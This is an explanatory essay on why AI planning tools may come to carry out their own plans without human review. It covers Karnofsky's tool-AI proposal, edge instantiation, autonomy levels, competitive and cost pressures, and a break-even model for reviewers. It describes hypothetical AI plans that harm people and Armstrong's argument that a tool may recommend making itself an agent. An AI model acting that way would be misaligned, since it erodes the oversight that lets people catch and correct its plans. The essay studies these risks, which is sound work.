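# Economic pressure for AI planning tools to execute their own recommendations

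## What separates a planning tool from an agent, and why was the difference thought to make AI safer?

A planning tool is an AI system that works out a course of action and reports it to a person, who decides whether to carry it out. A route planner, for example, picks a way to the airport, and the driver decides whether to take it. Since the early 2010s, some writers on AI safety have proposed that far more powerful AI should take the same form, arguing that a system that only gives advice changes nothing until a person acts on it. The standard objection is that reading and checking plans takes time and money, so the owners of a good planning tool have an economic reason to connect it to automatic execution, where its recommendations take effect without a person approving them first. The strength of this objection depends largely on how much review costs and how many bad plans it catches.

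An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. An agent is an AI system that acts itself, such as by running commands, sending messages or making purchases. A planning tool is close to an oracle, since anyone who asks an oracle how to get something done receives a plan. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided agents into "genies" and "sovereigns". *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for an online reading group, describes a genie as carrying out one high-level command and then waiting for the next, and a sovereign as acting on its own in pursuit of aims that may be very long-range.

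"Agent" is now used more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. In current writing on agents, "tool" usually means a function that the agent can call, such as a web search, so an agent with many tools is very different from a planning tool.

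### Karnofsky's proposal

The best-known case for planning tools comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend a small charity, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected that a machine much more intelligent than people would pursue some goal and that nobody would be able to stop it, so it wanted to find a safe goal in advance. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the goal was safe, because complex plans usually fail when they have no feedback loops. He thought the institute had overlooked a less dangerous kind of machine, called "tool AI".

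Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program plans routes far better than its user does, but it is not designed to get anyone to drive them. Karnofsky then described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase a chosen quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and the alternatives that also scored well, whereas an agent executes the action.

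He had sketched the program a year earlier in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, an experienced programmer who supported the institute. Simplified from the version in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), and with the agent's ending added, it looks like this:

```
goal = interpret(request)
best_score = -infinity
for plan in possible_plans:
    outcome = predict(plan, data)
    if score(outcome, goal) > best_score:
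        best_score = score(outcome, goal)
        best = plan

report(best)      # last line of a planning tool
execute(best)     # last line of an agent, in its place
```

All the difficult work happens above the last line. `interpret` turns the user's request into a scoring rule, and `predict` uses a fixed body of data to estimate what would follow from each plan. A planning tool that could devise better strategies than any human would therefore contain everything an equally capable agent needs except one function call.

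Karnofsky thought a tool would be safer than an agent, first because nothing happens until a person acts on its plans. He also thought it would have no motive to deceive. The program uses the quantity being maximised to rank plans, but contains no instruction to bring about a world in which that quantity is high. It may misread a request and put the wrong plan on top, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to mislead users intentionally in how it displays the results. Here he disagreed with the institute's discussions of oracles, which, as he read them, imagined a confined agent with its own goals, whereas a tool would have no such goals to contain. Users could also ask a tool what would follow from giving an agent some goal, and reconsider that goal before building the agent.

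In the emails he called such a tool "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to seize control of the world than about a software accident. The proposal was meant to prevent machines from doing things nobody wanted, and it offers very little protection against people who want to do terrible things.

The argument also depended on programmers being able to separate calculating an answer from acting on it. Karnofsky thought this was possible for nearly all software in 2012, but he was less sure by 2016, when he wrote Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He thought that with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it hard to see how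 a system had reached its answer. He did not give up on tools, but he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

Today's agents, which run on language models, fit about half of the original description. A language model produces text, and when it "calls a tool", in Lassiter and Bent's sense, it issues a response that triggers other software to run. The final step, execution, therefore still happens outside the model, and a developer can have a person review the command first. That person sees the command, perhaps with an explanation written by the same model, but not the ranked list of scored alternatives that Karnofsky expected the user to inspect.

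### Plans that score best and horrify

A family might ask a planning tool how to spend as little as possible next month. The top-scoring plan cancels the home insurance, turns off the heating in January and stops buying the grandmother's heart medicine. Each item lowers the total, which is all the family asked for. They would be appalled, but they hadn't thought to rule the plan out because any human adviser would have known not to suggest it.

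This is called edge instantiation, the tendency of strong optimisation to meet a stated goal with an extreme solution that the person who set the goal would reject. The Alignment Forum's *Edge instantiation*, an encyclopedia entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute last edited in 2016, presents it as a systematic effect. Vague wording alone would give a random spread of interpretations, most of them fairly ordinary. But a search that maximises some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values, an observation the entry credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The family constrained only the total, so the medicine could fall to zero.

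Adding rules helps less than one would hope, because if the family forbids one extreme, the new maximum probably lies at another. If they exempt medicine, the next-best plan may be to stop buying fresh food, and if they exempt food too, it may be to sell the car that gets someone to work. Asking for less doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that any total under £1,000 counts as complete success and that further savings earn nothing. A system that maximises the probability of success will still prefer to freeze every bank card in the house, since that removes the small chance that somebody overspends. In the Alignment Forum entry's example, a machine told to fill a cauldron with water floods the workplace, because filling the cauldron over and over raises the chance that it is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

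The entry offers this as a hypothesis about very capable systems and predicts a much milder problem in weak ones, which search fewer options. A budgeting program that knows only ten ways to save money is unlikely to find a horrifying one. If the hypothesis is right, improving the planner makes its top plan stranger and makes it more important that a person reads it.

That person's job is to reject the extreme solutions that the goal failed to exclude. If the budgeting program ends in `execute`, the medicine stops, but if it ends in `report`, somebody can read the line about the medicine and reject it. The reader doesn't have to write down everything the family cares about, which is probably impossible, and only has to recognise a violation, which is usually easier. The protection is limited by the reader's detection rate, the share of bad recommendations that he or she stops.

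In *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined asking a machine to prevent human suffering. It finds two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would print both and people would choose the second. Armstrong thought a real list would look much worse, with page after page of variations on killing and lobotomising and possibly no acceptable plan. He still thought such a list would be worthwhile, because the designers would learn from it that they had misstated the goal, and they could restate it and ask again.

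Armstrong noticed another safeguard: when people carry out a plan by hand, they can stop halfway. If the plan is to kill named individuals one after another, an agent could work through the whole list, while people would grow suspicious after the first two. This protection comes from slow human execution and is separate from approval. Someone who approves a plan and lets software carry it out within hours keeps the veto but loses the chance to reconsider partway through. Armstrong nonetheless judged tools only slightly safer than free agents, mainly because the reader of a complicated plan depends on the machine's own summary of it.

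### Between advice and action

`report` and `execute` are the two ends of a range. Bostrom's genies and sovereigns, for instance, might have a preview function that describes their actions before they take them. Engineers have graded such arrangements for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

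Most AI agents fit one of four arrangements. Suppose the family now gives its budgeting program access to the bank account and the pharmacy's website.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | The heart medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Answers a permission prompt before every action | The action waits | The order stands until someone agrees to cancel it |
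| Approval of a whole plan | Reads the full list once, before anything starts | Nothing starts | The order stands, unless someone approves the list without noticing that line |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | Watches the work and can halt it | The work continues | The program cancels the order unless someone is quick |
| Review afterwards | Reads a log of what the program did | The work is already finished | The program has cancelled the order, and the family can only reinstate it |

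The important boundary in the table is between approval and supervision. When a person must approve each step or plan before it takes effect, there is a human in the loop, and the work stops if that person is absent or distracted. Under supervision or later review, actions go ahead even if nobody is paying attention, so both are forms of automatic execution, however attentive the supervisor is. Later review is also of little use when the family cannot undo the harm, such as when the grandmother has a heart attack before they reorder her medicine.

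Real products mix these arrangements. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts the mixtures into five levels of autonomy, according to the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user. An *operator* directs the work and must approve the agent's suggestions before the agent executes them. A *collaborator* edits the agent's draft plan, does some of the tasks, and can take over the rest at any time. A *consultant* comments on the plan and may be able to pause the work, but the agent leads, and the consultant has to ask for changes and may have no way to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets one of a specified set of risky situations. An *observer* can monitor the agent and switch it off.

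Feng and colleagues run one imaginary agent through the levels, holding constant its underlying model, its software tools and the user's request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The exercise supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. For example, a very capable agent can still ask before every action. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep people in the loop, because nothing technical forces them out, but removing them may take only a change of settings.

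### Will the human step last?

Tallinn raised this difficulty within days of first discussing the idea with Karnofsky. A system that merely reports is inherently unstable, he wrote, because anyone can connect a trivial "master" program to it:

```
repeat:
    plan = planning_tool(goal)
    execute(plan)
```

Someone can write this loop without access to the planning tool's internals or any understanding of how it works. Tallinn imagined a master program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He added later in the correspondence that people would connect a planner to something that acts only once they were very confident that doing so was safe.

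Karnofsky's 2012 post partly allowed for that day. He suggested that because a planning tool might need to gather more data, its developers could gradually give it more freedom to do so, dropping particular steps of human review once those steps were clearly working as intended. He meant this only as an experimental process in one limited domain. But the same reasoning applies to any kind of plan that people have approved often enough without finding fault, and a good planning tool will build up that record by producing good plans.

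When Karnofsky considered pressure to build agents, he pictured a race for power, in which some programmer unleashes a dangerous machine out of "shortsighted greed" and against conventional wisdom. Tallinn had suggested to him that ordinary competition could also create this pressure, because groups running rival planners would each have a strong incentive to cut the time their machines sit idle, for example while waiting for a human to respond. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but said that it didn't seem very relevant. Later critics made it central to their arguments. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, for example, predicts that agents will displace tools. This could happen without anyone being greedy or reckless. If a planner is usually right and the slowest part of the process is the person reading its plans, its owners have a reason to stop paying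 that person to read them.

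## Why would people let a planning tool carry out its own plans?

The economic argument that people will connect planning tools to automatic execution has five premises:

1. Changing a tool's last line from `report` to `execute` costs very little.
2. People who consult a planning tool want results, and they value its advice mainly as a way to get them.
3. Reviewing plans takes time and money.
4. Whoever skips the review gains on competitors who keep it.
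5. Trust in a tool grows as its recommendations prove right.

These premises could support three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that people will let some planning tools carry out their own plans, which would be true if even one impatient owner did so. A stronger conclusion is that people will let most of them do so, which requires the premises to hold in most places where people use planners, including hospitals and town halls as well as trading floors. The strongest is that no advice-only arrangement is stable, because wherever people restrict an AI to giving advice, somebody will eventually have both a reason and the means to end the restriction. This conclusion would do the most damage to proposals like Karnofsky's. But even the weakest would be worrying if a single planner were powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, since that planner might be one of the few allowed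 to act.

Letting a planning tool carry out its own plans is easiest where software can already control the systems involved. A few lines of code let a budgeting program make payments through a bank's website, but a car with only pedals and a steering wheel would need new hardware before a route planner could drive it. Karnofsky reasonably told Tallinn that connecting Google Maps to a car wasn't easy, but most of what an office worker does in a day already goes through a computer.

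### Does human advice earn its cost?

Karnofsky told Tallinn that he expected AI to develop in the form of planning tools because software naturally tends to make suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that most software doesn't do this. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without asking the user. Factory robots move their own arms, though a manufacturer could have them suggest each movement to a worker by flashing lights on a bracelet. Yudkowsky thought people overestimated how often software consults them because they notice the programs that do.

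He explained the pattern by arguing that designers keep a person in the process if that person adds more than they cost, and that human advice is usually too expensive or adds too little. His exceptions came from fields where machines still lacked some human ability. In theorem proving, for example, a person might suggest the route to a proof and leave the program to follow it. If he was right, human reviewers will keep their jobs only until machines acquire the abilities those reviewers were kept for.

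This was a side point in a reply mostly about whether designing a safe planning tool would take the same expertise as designing a safe agent. His examples also prove less than they seem to. Engineers did review the fuel system, but they tested its rule thoroughly once, before anyone bought the car, instead of reviewing every decision. That makes sense for a program that makes the same narrow decision millions of times. But engineers have no such rule to test in advance when a planner invents a new business strategy, and a person who reads the strategy may prevent an expensive mistake.

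Reading a plan may not help people judge it. Yudkowsky imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If people can't verify that the protein will fold as predicted, they have to trust the planner. As plans become harder to understand, review costs more and reviewers catch fewer problems, so there is less economic reason to pay for review.

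### Advice as a substitute for results

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* treats advice as a poor substitute for what people want. Drivers want to be at their destination without having driven there, rather than get good directions from Google Maps. Investors want the profit from a share that will be a bargain for a few microseconds, rather than excellent advice about it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that the industry is pushing towards agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

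Programmers provide some of the best evidence of what people delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100.

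These people clearly wanted the work done for them, but they are not a random sample, because they had already chosen to use an agent. They also kept most of the planning, which Karnofsky's tool would do for them. The figures therefore support the premise that people want results, but do not show that they are eager to hand over the choice of plan as well. When users let Claude make more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight when users kept control of execution, so the people who gave up most of the planning also checked in least often.

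### When competitors skip the review

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, argued that the owners of an oracle would have many temptations to turn it into an agent. Their clearest example was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each order. They expected financial firms to exploit most advances in AI quickly, with little opportunity to vet the decisions, and they concluded that oracles were unlikely to remain pure oracles for long.

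Sotala and Yampolskiy found the same pressure in warfare. Some missile defences gave operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, and the US military wanted its robot weapons to move from having a human in the loop to having a supervisor "on the loop". They expected autonomous systems to take over any broad field that combines high stakes, opponents and a need for speed. A side whose opponents already rely on such systems may have little choice but to do the same.

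Ordinary businesses might face a slower version of this race. Suppose that two freight brokers use AI to plan shipments, and that each earns £10 million a year while its staff approve every booking. If one stops requiring approval, it answers customers faster and earns £14 million, while its rival falls to £4 million. If both stop, neither is faster than the other, some bad bookings slip through, and each earns £8 million. Each broker earns more by dropping approval whatever its rival does, so both drop it and end up earning less than when they started. Neither could prevent this alone, even if it saw it coming. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly predict in *Gradual Disempowerment* that, across the economy, companies that insist on strict human oversight will probably fall well behind those that don't, and may become uncompetitive.

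The prediction depends heavily on the numbers. A £5 million fine for unreviewed bookings would reverse both brokers' choices, because a broker that dropped the review would earn £9 million instead of £10 million, or £3 million instead of £4 million. Speed also matters much less for some decisions. A health authority loses little by spending a month reading an AI's plan for a hospital that will take years to build.

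A firm may even profit from keeping people in charge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues in which workers must make an effort to find information the AI lacks. A loan officer, for instance, might phone an applicant's employer and learn that the factory is about to close. If the AI usually decides, such calls rarely change anything, so the officer stops making them and the bank loses the information. The bank may therefore do better if the officer decides, even if the AI makes better predictions on average. Where this holds, commercial interest can keep an advice-only arrangement stable even if no law or promise protects it.

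Gwern describes reliance on tools as a "highly unstable equilibrium", but concedes that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Gwern still expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. This claim is weaker and much easier to defend than the claim that every advice-only arrangement will fail.

Some owners might connect a dangerous system even if they had no competitors. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller's example of someone close to death. If such a person cares mainly about their own survival, even a small chance that a freed AI will save them is better than near-certain death. The same reasoning applies to a government losing a war. These cases are weak evidence of what most owners would do, but they make it harder to believe that everyone would hold back.

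### How trust removes the reader

People who trust a planning tool have less reason to review its plans, because they expect to gain little from doing so. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its staff's success rate on their hardest coding tasks doubled between August and December, while the number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covered the same research, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and allowed it more autonomy as they gained experience. These findings are mostly about programmers, whose mistakes are often easy to undo, so they are weak evidence of how quickly surgeons or judges would come to trust a machine.

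A good record also justifies less trust than people may give it. If a planner produces 1,000 similar plans without a failure, its owner can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about three in 1,000. That may be good enough for grocery orders, but if one plan in 10,000 would bankrupt the owner, 1,000 successes are far too few to rule that out.

Sotala and Yampolskiy described how trust in an AI tool could make the human role meaningless even before the tool can act on its own. They cited a warning about APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As the medical profession came to trust it, acting on its recommendations might become routine and challenging them might become difficult, until the program was in effect making clinical decisions. Officials might also follow an AI's advice to protect themselves from blame. Soldiers who trust a robot that points out snipers could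 already be seen as carrying out its orders, in which case giving the robot its own gun would only remove a formality.

Language models may speed this up because their plans are seldom as horrifying as the older literature predicted, and an owner who never sees a horrifying plan has little reason to keep reading them. One commenter on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion, argued that a robot running on a language model would probably fill the cauldron in *Edge instantiation* without flooding the workplace, because such models already interpret most requests with considerable common sense.

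### Arguments that survive free review

If a perfect reviewer could check every plan instantly and for free, cost would no longer be a reason to remove the reviewer, and most of the competitive pressure to do so would disappear. Two other arguments for agents would remain, so they aren't economic arguments in the same sense, although both could affect what people buy.

One reason, according to Gwern, is that agents learn and reason better than tools. He argues that an agent can always choose not to act, so it can do at least as well as a tool, and better when acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to make up for what it loses by experimenting.

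Acting can help a system learn because it lets the system choose what to learn from. A laboratory might have 10,000 chemical compounds and enough money to test 100. A program that chooses its own tests can concentrate on the compounds it is least sure about and adjust its choices after each result, whereas one that learns from whichever 100 the staff happen to pick may get many results it could have predicted. Gwern extends the point to systems that choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, or how to adjust their own training.

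Most of these choices, however, are compatible with a tool that only gives advice. It could decide what to read and how long to think, then print a plan for somebody to approve. Gwern's argument is strong against a tool that passively processes fixed data, like the one Karnofsky sketched, but much weaker against one that works actively on its answer and then stops. The argument counts directly against human approval only when the system must act on the outside world to learn, such as by running the laboratory tests. Even then, the perfect free reviewer could approve each test without slowing anything down.

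Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* similarly argues that any intelligence can do more by exploring a problem than by going straight to a finished answer. Its evidence is that the length of coding tasks AI can handle seems to have begun growing much faster after the release of the first "reasoning model", a model trained to work through a problem before answering. This suggests that exploring gives AI systems a large advantage. But a reasoning model can explore while working out its answer and still leave the final decision to a person.

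Armstrong made the other argument in *Tools want to become agents*. When an owner asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. The best plan for almost any goal could therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable. For example, a family that asks its budgeting program how to save money might be told to give the program the bank password and let it switch energy suppliers whenever prices change. The tool might also recommend this less explicitly, through a complicated plan that creates an agent as a side effect or leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

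A commenter objected that a tool with a limited task, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping, would have no use for an agent that keeps going. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. He also conceded that his example was a toy one and that the real question was how far it generalised. The argument probably doesn't apply to a program that ranks only road routes, because handing over control isn't among the options it considers. For a general planner, the argument gives a reason to expect it to recommend automatic execution, but a person would still have to accept the recommendation, which a tired reviewer with a good tool might readily do.

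### How large is the prize?

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tried to put numbers on a dispute between Gwern and the physicist Max Tegmark, who advocates controllable tools. It models an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme forms. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", it can replace them, and its owners can make more agents by buying more computing power. The production side of the model, with simplified symbols, looks like this:

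```
Tool World:    Y = K^a × (A × H)^(1 − a)
Agent World:   Y = K^a × (A × (H + wN))^(1 − a)
```

Here `Y` is output, `K` is physical capital, `A` is the level of technology and `H` is the number of human workers. `N` is the number of AI agents, each doing the work of `w` people, and Sytsma varied `w` between one and ten. The exponent `a` is capital's share of output, set at 0.35. Tool World can add workers only as fast as the population grows, while Agent World can increase `N` as fast as it can pay for hardware. Agents also do research, which raises `A`.

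Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and by 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A minority of runs with explosive growth pulled these averages up. At the median growth rates, 4.6% a year against 2%, Agent World's GDP would still be about 1.7 times as large. Tool World came out ahead in roughly 2% of runs, by a small margin, when the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

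The model doesn't show that a society would get this faster growth by removing human approval. It assumes that people have already solved the problem of making AI pursue the goals they intend, so no agent in it does anything disastrous. It also defines Tool World as limited by the number of humans, so Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World unsurprising. Tool World contains only specialised AI, whereas the AI in Agent World can do anything a person can. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of more capable AI with the effect of letting AI act alone. An economy in which highly capable AI planners did most of the thinking and people approved their plans would fall somewhere between the two, but the model doesn't estimate where.

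It does suggest that delegating only part of the research to agents might bring little benefit. Growth was only marginally faster than in Tool World when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but at least 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045 when they made up 90% or more. If anything like this is true, people who had delegated some of their research would have a strong reason to delegate the rest.

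Sytsma also calculated that a society would prefer Tool World if its safety were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP over the 20 years, depending on the society's attitude to risk. The report describes this as a fairly low threshold if the alternative might be human extinction. But a company chooses for itself, and it would keep much of the profit from connecting its planner while bearing only a small part of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe. The model doesn't include rival firms or countries, so it can't show whether competition would force them to connect their planners.

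Other forecasts are lower. In a survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts predicted annual growth of 3.5% by 2050 if AI capabilities advanced extremely fast before 2030. Growth was 2.4% in 2025, and it averages 5.8% in Sytsma's Agent World. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because the respondents were asked for a realistic forecast and Sytsma was estimating an upper bound. But the lower figure is probably a better guide to the incentive people will feel.

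### Must tools and agents compete?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that tools and agents compete. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he compared intelligence to physical strength. With a forklift, Barak can lift more than a champion weightlifter, and nobody thinks the forklift has plans of its own. He argued that a language model could likewise supply almost unlimited intelligence to its user, whether a person or another AI, without being an agent itself.

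When asked about Gwern's essay, Barak replied that tools and agents specialise, but said he wasn't claiming that people would never build agents or that humans must always stay in the loop. Training a model to predict a fixed body of data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, because the model can learn from trillions of examples without acting and waiting for a result each time. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, went into this kind of prediction, with only a light "adapter" added to make it useful for conversation.

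This is a good reply to the claim that tools must be less intelligent than agents, though it is somewhat dated. If Second Thoughts is right about reasoning models, training a model to work through problems adds a good deal more than a light adapter. Barak's specialisation also takes place within a single system, where the predictor supplies the intelligence and the adapter directs it towards a goal. The tool remains as a component, but that doesn't ensure that a person reads its plan and decides what to do.

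Barak's picture may even strengthen the economic argument. He expected many agents with competing goals to share the same underlying models, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to stop waiting for human approval. If most of the intelligence is already in the shared model, turning it into an agent also takes little extra work.

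## When does it pay to drop human review?

The owner of a planning tool may be able to connect it to automatic execution in an afternoon, but first has to decide whether to keep the person who reviews its plans. Dropping the reviewer saves money if the reviewer's wages and the cost of delay exceed the losses from the bad plans the reviewer would have stopped. As the planner gets faster and more accurate, the delay matters more and there are fewer bad plans to stop.

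### The slowest step

Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to plan the day's deliveries and a manager takes 10 minutes to check the plan. The check takes up 14% of the 70 minutes. If a planning tool does the analyst's part in one minute, the check takes up 91% of the remaining 11 minutes. Skipping the check would have made the original process about 1.2 times as fast, but it would make the automated one 11 times as fast, so the firm now has far more to gain by dropping it.

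This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. If one step takes a share `r` of the total time and nobody can shorten it, speeding up everything else can make the whole at most `1/r` times as fast. The manager's share was originally one-seventh, so even an instant planner could make the process only seven times as fast.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the law to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of decisions, and a trading firm could hardly survive that limit. Gwern is therefore not surprised that Knight Capital lost a fortune to faulty software in 2012 before anyone stopped it. In his view, no profitable firm in that business can have many people in its decision loops, so when something breaks,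 they struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

The law is about how long one plan takes, not how many plans a firm can handle. A tool that produces a plan every minute produces 480 in an eight-hour day, while one manager, at 10 minutes per plan, can check 48. Ten managers could keep up, so a firm can clear the backlog by paying for more reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this backlog in software teams, where a fleet of agents can produce more and more code without any increase in the number of people able to review it. Hiring doesn't shorten the 10-minute wait for each plan, but that delay may not matter much if the deliveries don't go out until tomorrow.

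### The break-even rule

Wages, delay and mistakes can all go into one comparison. Let `p` be the chance that a recommendation is bad, `d` the detection rate and `L` the loss that the deployer bears when a bad recommendation takes effect. Let `c` be the cost of the reviewer's time and `w` the cost of the delay. The expected cost of each recommendation is then:

```
Without review:    p × L
With review:       c + w + p × (1 − d) × L

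Review pays when:  p × d × L  >  c + w
```

The last line follows from subtracting the second line from the first. Its left side is the average loss the reviewer prevents per recommendation.

Suppose a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends one minute on each recommendation, so each review costs $0.50. Suppose also that a bad recommendation costs the deployer $500 and that delay costs nothing. One reviewer catches 90% of bad recommendations and another catches 13.6%, the rate in one experiment on human reviewers. The table shows the average loss each reviewer prevents per recommendation.

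| Chance that a recommendation is bad | Reviewer who catches 13.6% | Reviewer who catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.68 | $4.50 |
| 0.1% | $0.07 | $0.45 |

If 1% of recommendations are bad, both reviewers are worth the $0.50 they cost per review, although a delay costing more than 18 cents would be enough to rule out the weaker one. The break-even rates are 0.74% for the weaker reviewer and 0.11% for the better one, so neither is worth paying for at 0.1%. At that rate, the better reviewer still catches nine bad recommendations out of ten, but has to read about 1,100 recommendations to catch one, which costs roughly $556 to prevent a $500 loss.

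The rule leaves out some costs on each side. It assumes, for example, that reviewers never make a good recommendation worse. Gwern's history of "advanced chess", chess played with the help of programs, suggests that they eventually do. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, players contributed a great deal by choosing among their programs' suggested moves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. If reviewers wrongly block one good recommendation worth $20 in every 200 reviews, they add 10 cents to the average cost of a review.

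However, dropping the review rarely saves the whole $0.50. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reducing supervision moves the work of checking elsewhere. Somebody still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, keep records while it works, then validate the result and repair any damage. If this adds $0.20 per recommendation, dropping the review saves only $0.30, and the better reviewer is worth keeping even at 0.1%.

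Better software can also make reviewing cheaper without making it more effective. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. The existing display was a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, and participants using it missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In the rule's terms, `c` fell and `d` stayed the same. Halving the cost of a review to 25 cents would make the better reviewer worth keeping at 0.1%, but just as many bad recommendations would get through.

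### The option of doing nothing

The rule compares acting after a review with acting without one, so even a poor reviewer appears more valuable as the possible loss grows. But the owner could also choose not to act on the recommendation. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) calculates how this third option changes the value of checking. The paper is about software agents deciding whether to rely on information they stored earlier, but the same arithmetic applies to a person approving a plan.

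Suppose that forgoing a plan costs the owner $20 and that there is a 1% chance the plan is bad. If a bad plan would cost less than $20, the owner should go ahead whatever the reviewer thinks, so the review is a waste of money. If a bad plan would cost far more, even approval may not justify going ahead. Approval by the weaker reviewer lowers the chance that the plan is bad only from 1% to 0.87%. If a bad plan would cost more than about $2,300, the expected loss after approval is still greater than $20, so the owner should forgo the plan. Approval by the better reviewer lowers the chance to 0.1%, which raises the limit to about $19,800.

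A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the owner does. This weakens the economic case for automatic execution where the stakes are highest. Even if a reviewer is too unreliable to be worth $0.50, it doesn't follow that the plan should go ahead without one, because a very dangerous plan may not be worth carrying out at all.

### When someone else bears the loss

So far the deployer has paid for every mistake. Now suppose that, besides the 0.1% of recommendations that are bad in the ordinary way, one in a million causes a disaster costing $10 million. Disasters then cost an average of $10 per recommendation, 20 times the expected cost of ordinary mistakes. Suppose also that the law or the deployer's bank balance limits what it can lose in a disaster to $1 million. The table gives the average loss each reviewer prevents, assuming that they catch disastrous recommendations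 as often as ordinary bad ones.

| Losses counted | Reviewer who catches 13.6% | Reviewer who catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes only | $0.07 | $0.45 |
| Ordinary mistakes and the full disaster | $1.43 | $9.45 |
| Ordinary mistakes and the deployer's $1 million share | $0.20 | $1.35 |

If the better reviewer is available, the review is worth its $0.50 cost to both society and the deployer. If only the weaker one is available, the review prevents $1.43 of harm but saves the deployer only $0.20, so the deployer drops it and leaves other people to bear most of the risk. The deployer would keep the weaker reviewer only if it were liable for at least $3.2 million, and would drop even the better one if its liability fell below about $56,000. Raising liability is one remedy, but a firm can't pay more than it owns. The deployer probably wouldn't learn of the danger from experience either,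 since it has about a 90% chance of getting through 100,000 recommendations without the disaster.

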